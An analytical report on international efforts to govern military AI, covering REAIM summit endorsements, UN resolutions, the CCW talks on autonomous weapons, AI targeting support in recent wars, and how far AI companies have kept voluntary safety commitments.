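| Seoul Blueprint for Action (September 2024) | 61 | 63 (December 2024) | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña Pathways to Action (February 2026) | 35 | 45 (July 2026) | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

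Endorsements have fallen since the Seoul summit partly because fewer countries attended the one in A Coruña. By the first counts, 64% of the countries at Seoul endorsed its declaration, compared with 41% at A Coruña. At Seoul's rate, 54 of the 85 countries at A Coruña would have signed. Lower attendance therefore accounts for about seven of the 26 lost endorsements, and greater reluctance for the other 19. Some of that reluctance was temporary, because ten governments joined after A Coruña, compared with about two after Seoul.

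### Does the 2026 text ask for more?

The Seoul and A Coruña texts differ in their verbs. Sixteen of the twenty points in the Seoul text are requests for participants to affirm, recognise, stress or otherwise state something. Three more commit them to further talks or cooperation, and one encourages legal reviews and exchanges of information. The A Coruña text has 21 paragraphs of requests, and only two begin with a request to recognise or emphasise something. The others begin with verbs such as "conduct", "maintain", "ensure" and "promote".

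The American declaration, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, is a better test of whether these requests were new. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reproduces the final version. The table summarises the three texts' requests on the same subjects.

| Subject | US declaration (2023) | Seoul (2024) | A Coruña (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reviews | Take appropriate steps, such as legal reviews | Encourage effective review procedures | Conduct legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons |
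| Testing | Test rigorously throughout a system's life | Discuss testing protocols | Promote testing and include it in doctrine and purchasing |
| Training | Train those who use a system or approve its use | Staff should be able to understand what a system produces | Train operators and commanders, with a training phase before operational use |
| Records | Let defence staff audit data sources and documentation | Keep improving traceability | Maintain audit trails, with a way to report incidents |
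| Oversight | Have senior officials oversee high-consequence systems | Discuss national oversight mechanisms | Encourage a national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer |
| Malfunctions | Be able to detect them and respond, for example by switching the system off | Establish safeguards | Consider the risk of unexpected behaviour |
| Nuclear decisions | Nothing | Keep humans in control | Nothing |
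| Openness | Release appropriate information on implementation | Exchange good practices | Share national policies, explore visits and consider crisis communication |

The A Coruña text is more demanding than the Seoul text on almost every subject except nuclear weapons, and more detailed than the American declaration. For instance, it calls on states to update their risk assessments as systems and threats change, and to prepare for advances that could outpace their testing methods, including artificial superintelligence.

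But the A Coruña text's commitments are weaker than those in the American declaration. States that endorse the declaration say they "will" implement its measures and release appropriate information about how they do so. The A Coruña text only "invites" participants to act "as applicable", and many of its paragraphs add further conditions. For example, states should share information where consistent with national security and explore visits where feasible.

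The drafters also left out some of the more ambitious proposals from the Global Commission, a group of experts the organisers set up after the first summit. RSIS finds only two of the five core recommendations from the Commission's final report in the text. The other three were a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a central network of experts. RSIS points out that every nuclear-armed state either voted against a separate General Assembly resolution on AI and nuclear weapons in 2025 or abstained. It attributes the omission of the forum and the network to the cost of new institutions.

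The A Coruña text may have looked more restrictive than it is because it left out a sentence from the Seoul text. That sentence said that work on responsible AI can proceed in parallel with research and development and does not hamper them.

### Who signed and who stayed out

The Spanish list contains 31 countries from Europe and its borders, including Türkiye, Georgia and Armenia, and 14 from elsewhere: Australia, Canada, Chile, Ecuador, Ghana, Japan, Kenya, Morocco, Pakistan, Panama, the Philippines, Senegal, Singapore and South Korea.

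At least 18 of the 63 states that endorsed the Seoul text have not endorsed the latest declaration, which has 45 endorsers. The number is higher if any of those 45 did not endorse the Seoul text. Eight NATO members are absent from the current list: the United States, Poland, Slovakia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro and North Macedonia. At least ten of the states that dropped out are therefore outside NATO.

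Most of the governments that were active in earlier rounds have endorsed the new text, including all five co-hosts of the Seoul summit (South Korea, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain). Wang, reporting for the *South China Morning Post* in 2023, named ten important American partners that had joined the US declaration, including Australia and South Korea, and all ten have also endorsed the new text. The states that have not endorsed it include Estonia, Libya and the Dominican Republic, which had endorsed the US declaration, and Bahrain, which had agreed to help chair one of that declaration's working groups.

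NATO membership is the best predictor of whether a state signed. Three quarters of NATO members have endorsed the declaration, compared with 13% of other UN members, although most of those others did not attend the summit. Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines, which the United States also has treaties to defend, all endorsed it. Most signatories are therefore American allies, even though the United States rejected the text.

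France, Germany, Britain, Italy, Sweden, South Korea and Türkiye all export weapons on a large scale and all signed, so having an arms industry does not predict refusal. AI capability does not predict it either, except at the very top. The two leading AI powers refused, but Britain, France, Canada, Japan and South Korea, which also have strong AI industries, signed. This fits the expectation that a weapon's main users will be the hardest to win over as a code becomes more specific. However, two refusals are very little evidence, and the two governments may have had different reasons.

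### Were the commitments too concrete?

Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament research institute who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Yet at five regional consultations in 2024, states had said they wanted to move beyond principles and political commitments, according to Afina's *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance*. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) had also called for concrete actions after the Seoul summit.

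A government can want practical help but not new duties. In the consultations, states in every region stressed training and shared expertise, and Afina found that their resources varied widely. Keeping an audit trail for each system is routine for a large defence ministry but could be a heavy burden for a small one that buys its AI abroad. Small states may have worried about this burden even though the requests in the text were conditional. Members of the Hague Code on missiles took years to submit a form much simpler than an audit trail.

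This explanation fits the losses outside NATO reasonably well, but it has two weaknesses. First, Seoul's text was already more practical than its predecessor, as Lee noted at the time in *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military*, yet total support did not fall. Second, concrete wording can hardly explain the American refusal, because the United States had written similar measures itself and promised to implement them.

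### Were governments afraid of falling behind?

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries. He said Russia and China were moving very fast.

The A Coruña text does not create much of a dilemma, however, because it does not call on states to give up any weapon or use of AI. Its main drawback is delay. If thorough testing holds up a targeting system by six months, a rival that skips the tests has its system first. But an army also benefits from testing, since a system that misidentifies targets may attack its own troops. For measures like these, the assurance game or even plain self-interest describes the choice better than the prisoner's dilemma.

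The fear of falling behind may have grown since 2023, but it does not explain why some of the most exposed countries still signed the latest declaration. Ukraine signed even though it is fighting a larger enemy and has more reason than any other endorser to fear delay. The fear was also there from the beginning. The Hague text warned that a state that adopts AI too slowly may suffer a military disadvantage, and the United States and, by most accounts, China endorsed it.

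### Did tension between Washington and Europe put governments off?

Several delegates told Reuters that uncertainty over future US-European relations made some countries hesitate to sign joint texts. RSIS mentions worries in the weeks before the summit that the United States might annex Greenland, and disputes over Ukraine and the regulation of technology companies.

If governments stayed out to avoid annoying Washington, those that depend most on American protection should be missing from the signatories, but only some are. Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia or its territory of Kaliningrad, did not sign. Finland and Norway also border Russia, but they signed. So did Denmark, which handles Greenland's foreign relations and had the most direct quarrel with Washington, and South Korea and Japan, which rely heavily on American forces.

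Among the states that did not sign, transatlantic tension could account for at most the eight NATO members and perhaps a few others with close ties to Washington. It may also have delayed some of the ten states that signed late.

### How American policy changed

The American position changed within about a year. In September 2024 the United States endorsed the Seoul text. That December it neither opposed nor abstained on Resolution 79/239, the General Assembly's first resolution on military AI as a whole. A year later it voted against the follow-up, Resolution 80/58, which the Netherlands and South Korea had again drafted. It then refused to endorse the A Coruña text and did not attend the UN talks that followed in June 2026.

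American diplomats gave their reasons during the drafting of Resolution 80/58. *The UN's (In)formal Exchanges on Military AI* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by an analyst in Singapore's defence ministry, reports that they repeated their opposition to over-regulating AI and to global governance of AI at the UN. The objection to over-regulation could apply to almost any international text on AI, however mild, but the objection to UN governance does not strictly apply to REAIM, which is outside the UN.

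This is the best explanation of the American refusal, because policy changed while most of the content stayed close to what the United States had already accepted. It may also explain why some other states stopped signing. In 2023 and 2024 Washington actively recruited endorsers for its own declaration, so governments could earn American goodwill by signing. In 2026 they no longer had that incentive. Its loss would affect states with little interest in military AI more than states that cared about the content, which fits the large drop in signatories outside NATO. This is still a guess, because those governments have not explained their decisions.

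The third summit's delay may also have contributed. RSIS notes that the organisers had planned it for the second half of 2025, and thinks governments lost momentum before it took place.

### Why did China stop endorsing the texts?

China's decisions suggest that it considered how specific a text was as well as who sponsored it. In 2023 it apparently accepted a Dutch text and declined an American one. Distrust of the United States could explain that choice, but so could the Dutch text's much vaguer wording. In 2024 China refused a more specific text offered by the Netherlands and South Korea, even though it had sent a delegation to the summit and joined the ministerial discussion.

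The Seoul text included a nuclear clause, which nuclear-armed states might resist, and a reference to the American declaration as one of several useful initiatives. The A Coruña text contained neither, but China still refused to sign it, so those passages cannot have been the only obstacle. China may have found the practical measures too intrusive, or seen little reason to accept limits that the United States had just rejected. Both explanations fit the three decisions.

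### A draft code by Chinese and American experts

A text from a neutral author could help to distinguish between these explanations. The *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems* from the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a private mediation organisation, came out of two years of in-person and online consultations among Chinese, American, European and Latin American experts. They included academics and former officials with experience in the military, diplomacy, intelligence, weapons design and law.

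The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue wanted to get away from public positions and find out whether discreet talks could identify acceptable limits before AI-enabled systems became too common to restrict. Faced with the dilemma that Collingridge described in 1980, it chose to act early. It cautiously reported the experts' agreement that considering restrictions like those in the draft could make the systems safer and reduce the risk of accidental use or escalation.

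The code is an expert draft, like the air rules of 1923 and the Red Cross draft of 1956. Informed people from both countries were able to discuss limits and produce a shared draft, but former officials can concede points that a serving diplomat cannot, so the code does not show that either government would accept those limits. A formal response from Beijing or Washington would have been much better evidence on whether the sponsor was the obstacle.

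### Military AI at the United Nations

General Assembly resolutions on military AI have won far more support than the REAIM texts. Resolution 79/239 passed in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against and 5 states abstaining. It repeated much of the Seoul text but left out the references to weapons of mass destruction, and it asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. Palayer and Bruun report that Russia complained that the terms were unclear, that the resolution interfered with other talks and that the text reflected the views of a "non-inclusive group of states". The last complaint had some basis, since the Seoul organisers had excluded Russia.

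Resolution 80/58 passed a year later by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. It called for three days of "informal exchanges" in Geneva and required no outcome except a factual summary. Even this worried some governments, which asked during the drafting for confirmation that the meetings would not prejudge their national positions. One delegation wanted the meetings to have no official status, and someone suggested a series of webinars.

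*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that participants in the exchanges of 15 to 17 June 2026 discussed measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. The participants did not agree on what to do, but largely agreed that further consultations would be useful. South Korea's ambassador suggested that states spend the following months working out options for the General Assembly.

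Some observers think that this UN track drew support away from REAIM. RSIS rejects this because the same two countries sponsored both processes. But even without rivalry between sponsors, a government could prefer the UN and see no need to sign a second text elsewhere. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa took a similar view of the EU's space code.

Voting for a UN resolution is also much easier than endorsing the declaration. Governments that voted for Resolution 80/58 agreed to three days of talks, while those that endorsed the A Coruña text accepted a list of measures to carry out at home. The gap between 167 votes and 45 endorsements resembles the gap between the number of states that voted for the anti-satellite pledge in the General Assembly and the number that made the pledge themselves.

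### What have the endorsers done at home?

There is more evidence of meetings than of changed military practice. In March 2024, 161 participants from 60 countries gathered in Washington for the first meeting on the American declaration. They planned three working groups, which Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States would chair. One would cover testing and safeguards, another training and documentation, and the third legal reviews, senior oversight and bias. The groups were to exchange technical knowledge and develop standards.

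Some endorsers already had matching policies. Steene and Jenks trace the declaration's measure on bias to the Pentagon's own ethical principles for AI, and note that NATO has a nearly identical principle. A non-NATO country adopting its first such rule after signing would be better evidence that the declaration had an effect, but few such cases seem to be public.

The endorsers' promise to release information should make it easier to check whether their practices have changed, but each government decides what to release, and the text sets no date or format. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that in October 2024 Kathleen Hicks, then the Pentagon's second-ranking official, included the declaration in a list of achievements and said that close to 60 nations supported it. She was counting endorsements, so the figure doesn't show how many of those nations have changed their practices.

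Outsiders can see even less of what happens in combat. Steene and Jenks explain that the measure on auditable systems covers only audits by a state's own defence personnel and gives foreigners no right to inspect. Klare notes that American forces used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets in Iran between February and April 2026. The declaration calls for trained operators, rigorous tests and auditable records for such a system. Another endorser could not check whether the United States had met those standards, whereas it could check for debris after an anti-satellite test.

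### The Nairobi summit of April 2027

In February 2026, RSIS was unsure whether there would be a fourth REAIM summit. Kenya has since agreed to host one in Nairobi on 14 and 15 April 2027, the first in Africa, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to host global military AI summit in Nairobi in 2027* (2026). Kenya's special envoy on technology, Philip Thigo, has promised to focus on implementation. He also expects delegates to develop standards for how governments deal with private technology suppliers, according to The Standard's *Kenya to host global military AI Summit, a first for Africa*.

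Those standards could matter a great deal to countries that buy their military AI, because buyers can ask for test results and audit records before signing a contract. An African host may also win back some of the governments outside NATO that were missing in 2026. Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal are the only African states that have endorsed the A Coruña text.

RSIS has advised REAIM to move away from issuing a new text at every summit and focus on putting limits into practice. If Kenya follows that advice, there may be no new list of signatures to compare with the last one. The organisers could instead ask existing endorsers to report which measures they have adopted, with dates and documents. Even a dozen detailed replies would be better evidence of uptake than another count of endorsements.

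## Has the dispute over autonomous weapons crowded out wider rules for military AI?

The parties to the CCW have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In November 2026 they gave experts two more years to draft an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. Meanwhile, armies began to use AI on a large scale to recommend targets for people to approve, and the CCW talks mostly left those systems aside. The dispute over autonomous weapons probably drew attention away from them for several years. It explains less of the lack of wider rules today, because states now have other places to discuss AI targeting and some of its main users have shown little wish to do so.

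### From eleven principles to a set of elements

CCW parties held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In December 2016 they set up a formal group of government experts, a decision recorded in the United Nations' *Final report* (2017). In 2019 the parties adopted eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them.

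The experts' instructions then became slightly more ambitious. In 2021 the parties asked them to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 their task became formulating "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature (United Nations, 2025), a condition that let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same text.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, combined the proposals into a single draft in 2024. The experts met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted the result by consensus on 4 September 2026. He presented it the following week at a preparatory meeting for the review conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* is a machine transcript of that discussion, not an official record.

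Agreeing on a definition took years. A December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. On the group's last day, the chair said that the final wording covered systems based on what they can do, whatever their designers intended, according to another United Nations transcript. Under that reading, a weapon falls outside the definition if personnel have themselves determined the specific group of targets, but inside it if they give the weapon only a category and it works out which objects to attack. A missile sent against a tank column that an officer has identified would be outside, while a drone told to find and attack any tank in a valley would be inside.

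The other elements, none of them binding, state that compliance with the law requires control and human judgement, and list ways to reduce risks and keep people accountable.

The text lost several provisions in the search for consensus. Brazil, Ireland and Norway regretted losing the passages on predictability, reliability and traceability. Ireland also regretted the absence of a call for new legal reviews after a system has changed, and Norway the absence of a requirement for human authorisation of major changes to a weapon's mission or targets. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* relays a *Washington Post* report identifying them as the United States and Russia, whose diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the final day. According to the *Post*, they removed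 several passages, including a requirement that humans review targets identified by AI before an attack.

### Who opposed negotiating a treaty?

Support for negotiations grew quickly in the last year of the talks. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). By August 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70, including 66 of the CCW's 128 parties. In October a General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the abstainers, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

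That vote is the clearest public evidence of who opposed negotiations, because governments worded their objections more carefully in Geneva. The table summarises what several governments told the other parties in September.

| Government | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Russia | Sees no convincing case for new restrictions, and wants the group to remain a forum for discussion |
| Türkiye | Opposes using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument |
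| India | Wants more time to deliberate, and exchanges on how states apply the agreed elements |
| United States | Wants several years of detailed legal and technical work, with voluntary exchanges on national practice |
| Israel | Ready to continue discussions, but stresses that the result does not prejudge any outcome |
| Singapore | Thinks a treaty would achieve little without the states that have advanced systems |
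| China | Wants a mandate that every party can accept |
| France | Could accept a mandate to negotiate, but is ready to compromise |
| Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand | Want a mandate to negotiate now |

Seven countries formally proposed negotiations before the November conference, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They were Belgium, Panama and the five in the last row. The United States countered with a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument, while the ICRC and campaigners wanted a binding one within a year (Head Topics, *Russia Blocks UN Agenda on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

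Reports differ on where the middle group stands. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of reporting by *The Guardian*, lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye as opponents of a new binding law. That matches Türkiye's own statement but oversimplifies the position of France, which spent the conference seeking support for a mix of binding and non-binding rules, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. In September the other four had called for further work in the CCW without ruling a treaty in or out. Diplomats told *The Guardian* that Russia deliberately obstructed the talks, while the Americans looked for wording that everyone could accept.

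The parties reached agreement before dawn on Saturday 21 November. The conference president told reporters that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will instead "elaborate" an instrument by consensus over two years. Anews reports that they will also make recommendations on its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The parties also used "elaborate" in 2021, but they applied it to "possible measures" rather than an instrument.

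### Why the parties did not review the existing convention

A review conference is also supposed to examine how states are carrying out existing rules on weapons such as mines and incendiaries. The parties did not do this in November, which the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called "very unfortunate", Africanews reported.

The cause was a dispute over who may speak. Since 2023 Russia has argued that the rules of procedure give observers no automatic right to address the parties. At the opening of the September meeting it complained of "accusatory, politicized statements" by observers in earlier years, according to the United Nations transcript. It let that meeting go ahead because the subject was technical, but warned that this set no precedent. On 16 November its objection to the participation of the European Union and civil society groups blocked the agenda. Delegates moved to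 informal talks, and some formal meetings were cancelled because of the dispute (Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026)).

The dispute over autonomous weapons therefore did not displace the review from the agenda, at least not directly. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to silence criticism of its alleged use of such weapons in Ukraine. If so, the two disputes overlapped, but the quarrel over observers had begun years earlier and involved many kinds of accusations.

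The rest of the convention was already getting little attention. In 2025 the parties' annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will, while the experts on autonomous weapons met for ten days. New subjects also faced a veto. In September Russia rejected proposals to discuss explosive weapons in populated areas on the grounds that existing law was sufficient, so a shortage of time does not explain its opposition.

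### AI that recommends targets

AI targeting support, which lawyers usually call a decision support system, sorts through data such as satellite images, intercepted messages and records of people's movements. It proposes people or places to attack, and a person approves or rejects each proposal. Armies appear to use it far more than they use autonomous weapons. According to *The Guardian*, Israel and the United States have carried out tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran with AI-based targeting. Activists told the Associated Press that forces had used drones able to strike on their own in only a few instances.

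A person's control over an AI-assisted strike depends on how carefully they check the target. The *Post* reported that American forces used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. A single team checking 1,000 targets in that time would have had less than a minute and a half for each, while twenty teams would have had almost half an hour. Planners may also have examined many of the targets before the war. Without knowing how many teams there were or what had been checked beforehand, outsiders cannot tell how careful the checks were.

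These systems mostly fall outside the experts' definition, because a person intervenes before the attack. The chair's explanation leaves one important case unclear. Suppose software proposes twenty vehicles, an officer approves the list in a minute, and a drone attacks them without further instructions. Lawyers could disagree about whether the officer or the software determined the targets, and the weapon would fall outside the definition if the officer did.

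During the same war, a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed about 120 children. *Newsweek* wrote in November 2026 that press reports citing American officials had blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, and that the Pentagon had not yet released its findings. Palantir, which makes the Maven targeting system, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Whether AI played a large part in the mistake or none, rules on autonomous weapons would not have covered the strike if a person approved the target.

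### The case for and against crowding out

Much of the case for crowding out comes from Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta. They argue in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* that, until recently, international talks on military AI dealt almost entirely with autonomous weapons, a small part of the subject, and that wider debates on military AI fell behind those on civilian AI. The UN did not hold talks on military AI as a whole until June 2026, twelve years after the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons.

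The earlier debate may also have shaped what delegates talked about once they had a wider forum. In June, much of the legal discussion concerned humanitarian law and ideas such as "meaningful human control", both familiar from the talks on autonomous weapons. Delegates said much less about the companies that supply military AI or the mass surveillance that can provide targeting data. Joris and colleagues explain part of this more simply, by noting that the organisers were disarmament officials and most of the invited speakers were humanitarian lawyers.

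The older dispute arguably helped create the newer forums rather than crowding them out. By 2023 diplomats had spent nine years learning about AI in weapons, and a large coalition of campaigners was following the subject. The REAIM summits and the UN exchanges could draw on that knowledge, and Joris and colleagues describe the UN exchanges as a complement to the talks on autonomous weapons. It is also unclear what an earlier forum on targeting support would have discussed, since the systems were much less capable in 2014. But how much the dispute helped or hindered wider rules is a guess, because we can't know how the decade would have gone without the campaign against killer robots.

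### Which mechanisms were at work?

A shortage of meeting time is one of the four ways a dispute can crowd out a wider code, but it only partly applies here. The CCW experts had 30 days, while military AI had three in June 2026, when delegates spent a single hour on proposals for rules. But the experts' mandate covered only autonomous weapons, so a quicker agreement would not have freed those days for targeting support. Time is scarcer within small delegations. Panama cited Geneva's crowded disarmament calendar when it asked that any further talks short of negotiations last no more than five days. A foreign ministry with one expert on military technology has to choose which meetings that person attends. The dispute probably took some expertise away from the wider subject in this way, but little formal meeting time.

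There is no good evidence that governments have voted against wider rules because of autonomous weapons. The General Assembly's 2025 resolution on military AI received 167 votes in favor, close to the 163 for negotiations on autonomous weapons a year later. The United States opposed both, but its stated objections to the military AI resolution did not concern autonomous weapons.

Russia's position probably depends more on whether it has a veto than on whether it trusts the sponsor. In 2024 it voted against the Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI in the General Assembly, where it has no veto, and complained, among other things, that the resolution interfered with other talks. In 2026 it accepted a text on autonomous weapons that a Dutch ambassador had drafted under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where it could have blocked the text. The autonomous weapons talks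 gave Russia an argument against the wider talks on military AI, but it would probably have opposed them anyway.

The strongest argument that the dispute crowded out wider rules is that AI targeting support escaped notice. A machine that kills on its own is easy to picture and to fear, as napalm was in the 1960s, whereas software that ranks targets on a screen looks like ordinary office software. Autonomous weapons drew attention years before targeting support did, although targeting support has probably contributed to more deaths. This explanation is convincing for the years before 2023 but much less so since. When the UN did discuss targeting support, the United States and Israel did not take an active part, according to Joris and colleagues. And if the *Post*'s account is correct, American and Russian diplomats considered a rule on checking AI-identified targets and deleted it, which means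 they had noticed the problem and did not want the rule.

Rules on autonomous weapons could still have a permissive effect like the one Rosert proposed for incendiary weapons and landmines. If a treaty condemns only machines that act without people, an army could cite even a person's hurried approval of a target as proof that it acted responsibly. A requirement to review each target properly would reduce that danger, but the experts dropped the closest equivalent.

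### Would a voluntary text replace a treaty?

Supporters of a treaty fear that another voluntary text would take up time that states could spend writing binding rules. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), issued with two other organisations before the conference, called a treaty negotiation with a deadline the only credible response. The groups warned that further talks without such a negotiation would stall while armies kept developing and deploying the weapons. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) likewise describes autonomous weapons as already here and spreading fast.

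The ICRC's strongest argument, made at the September meeting, was that the elements agreed by consensus restated general principles but left out the specific guidance that weapons developers and users needed. The elements also left out two bans that the ICRC (2026) had requested in an August working paper, one on autonomous weapons that target people directly and one on unpredictable autonomous weapons. The ICRC said governments should settle these points in treaty negotiations and not use them as a reason for delay.

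Türkiye's position is the best evidence that a government can accept a voluntary text to avoid a treaty. Before joining the consensus, it stated for the record that the group's work should "neither serve as a step towards nor constitute the basis for" a binding instrument. It also denied that the text reflected settled customary law. If enough states attach such statements, the text will be weak evidence of customary law.

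Defenders of a voluntary text reply that a treaty without the main military powers would restrain the wrong countries. Singapore put this most clearly in September, when it shared the hope for binding rules but said a premature treaty would "hardly be considered effective" if states with significant capabilities stayed out. The October vote supports this worry, since the United States, Russia and Israel voted against even starting negotiations. Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons and that they could reduce harm to civilians.

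The United States also argued for going slowly on practical grounds. It said states had needed years to agree on a definition that was neither too broad nor too narrow, and that voluntary exchanges about national practice would inform any later instrument. But the *Post* reported that the American delegation also helped to remove detail from the text, which makes this argument less persuasive.

The CCW's texts have become more detailed over time, but no more binding. India said that the 2026 elements build on the eleven principles of 2019 and make them more concrete, and the parties now have an agreed definition and a deadline for an instrument. However, the late deletions removed some of the elements' precision. Norway pointed to an encouraging precedent, the CCW's talks on unexploded munitions in the early 2000s. Those talks led to a binding protocol in 2003, but the diplomats had a mandate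 to negotiate, which the opponents refused in 2026.

This episode offers stronger support than the missile, drone, space and cyber codes did for the expectation that governments fear voluntary rules will harden into binding ones. The opponents were willing to accept principles, a definition, regular meetings and even exchanges on how states apply the rules, but they resisted the step most likely to lead to a treaty.

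Inside the CCW, the voluntary text probably did not replace a treaty, because Russia alone could have blocked one, but it may be delaying a treaty elsewhere. The talks produce just enough progress to keep supporters of a treaty in Geneva, and several of them, including South Africa, have argued against moving the subject to another forum. States that wanted to ban cluster munitions faced the same choice and negotiated a ban outside the CCW.

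Some observers and former military officials now suggest preparing a separate process for autonomous weapons outside the CCW, according to the Cyprus Mail. The roughly 100 countries that wanted binding rules could start one without waiting for the CCW's experts to report in 2028. Russia could not veto the resulting text, but these countries would have to decide whether it was worth giving up such weapons while Russia, the United States and Israel remained free to use them.

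## How far do these lessons carry over to voluntary AI safety codes?

Since 2023 AI companies have made voluntary safety promises to governments, much as governments have made promises to each other about weapons. The companies have kept promises that required little sacrifice more reliably than those that required more, and four leading developers have weakened their pledges to pause dangerous work. In both respects they resemble states. But a government can write a company's promise into law and fine the company for breaking it, which nobody can do to a major military power.

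### What the civilian codes ask for

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House, which created no way to check whether companies kept them. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists the commitments. The companies promised to test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, share information about risks, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. The other four commitments covered labels for AI-generated sound and images, public reporting, research on risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change.

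The G7 countries issued their Hiroshima code later in 2023. Its eleven commitments cover areas such as risk management, data protection and technical standards. Companies don't sign it as they did the White House commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), since February 2025 they have instead been able to answer a long questionnaire about their practices, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes the answers in full.

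The Frontier AI Safety Commitments date from a civilian summit in Seoul in May 2024, four months before the military one in the same city. Each of the twenty companies that have signed them promised to publish a safety framework defining which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to posing one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the strictest clause, in which companies undertake "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risk below their own thresholds.

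The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Its signatories must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and have their models assessed by qualified independent evaluators if they can find any.

Companies that don't sign the EU code must still obey the AI Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that a company that follows the code is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. A company that refuses can prove its compliance in other ways. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A government that declines a code on drones or military AI faces no comparable legal obligation or fine.

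### Have companies kept their promises?

Wang and colleagues turned the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

A company with a low score may still have kept its promises, because most of the commitments did not require it to publish anything about its work. The wording was also vague enough that the two people scoring each company initially disagreed on about a quarter of the answers.

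Companies tended to do well where compliance was easy. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92%, but half the companies made no such models and got the points anyway, like members of the Hague Code that have no missiles to declare. The eight that did make them averaged 84%, still better than the result for any other commitment.

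Protecting model weights costs more, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on it. The average score was 17%, though the paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, which does not match the company scores it reports. Companies can reasonably withhold details about their security, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough to score two thirds.

Companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, while those that signed in September scored 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, a good record is little evidence of what the code changed, as Downs and colleagues argued about treaties.

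The main promise made in Seoul is easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework. By November 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had done so. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* found that all three Chinese signatories were among the eight that had not. This is a poor result, because writing such a document takes an AI company very little effort.

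The twelve published frameworks commit companies to less than they appear to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing provision for every criterion would score 54%.

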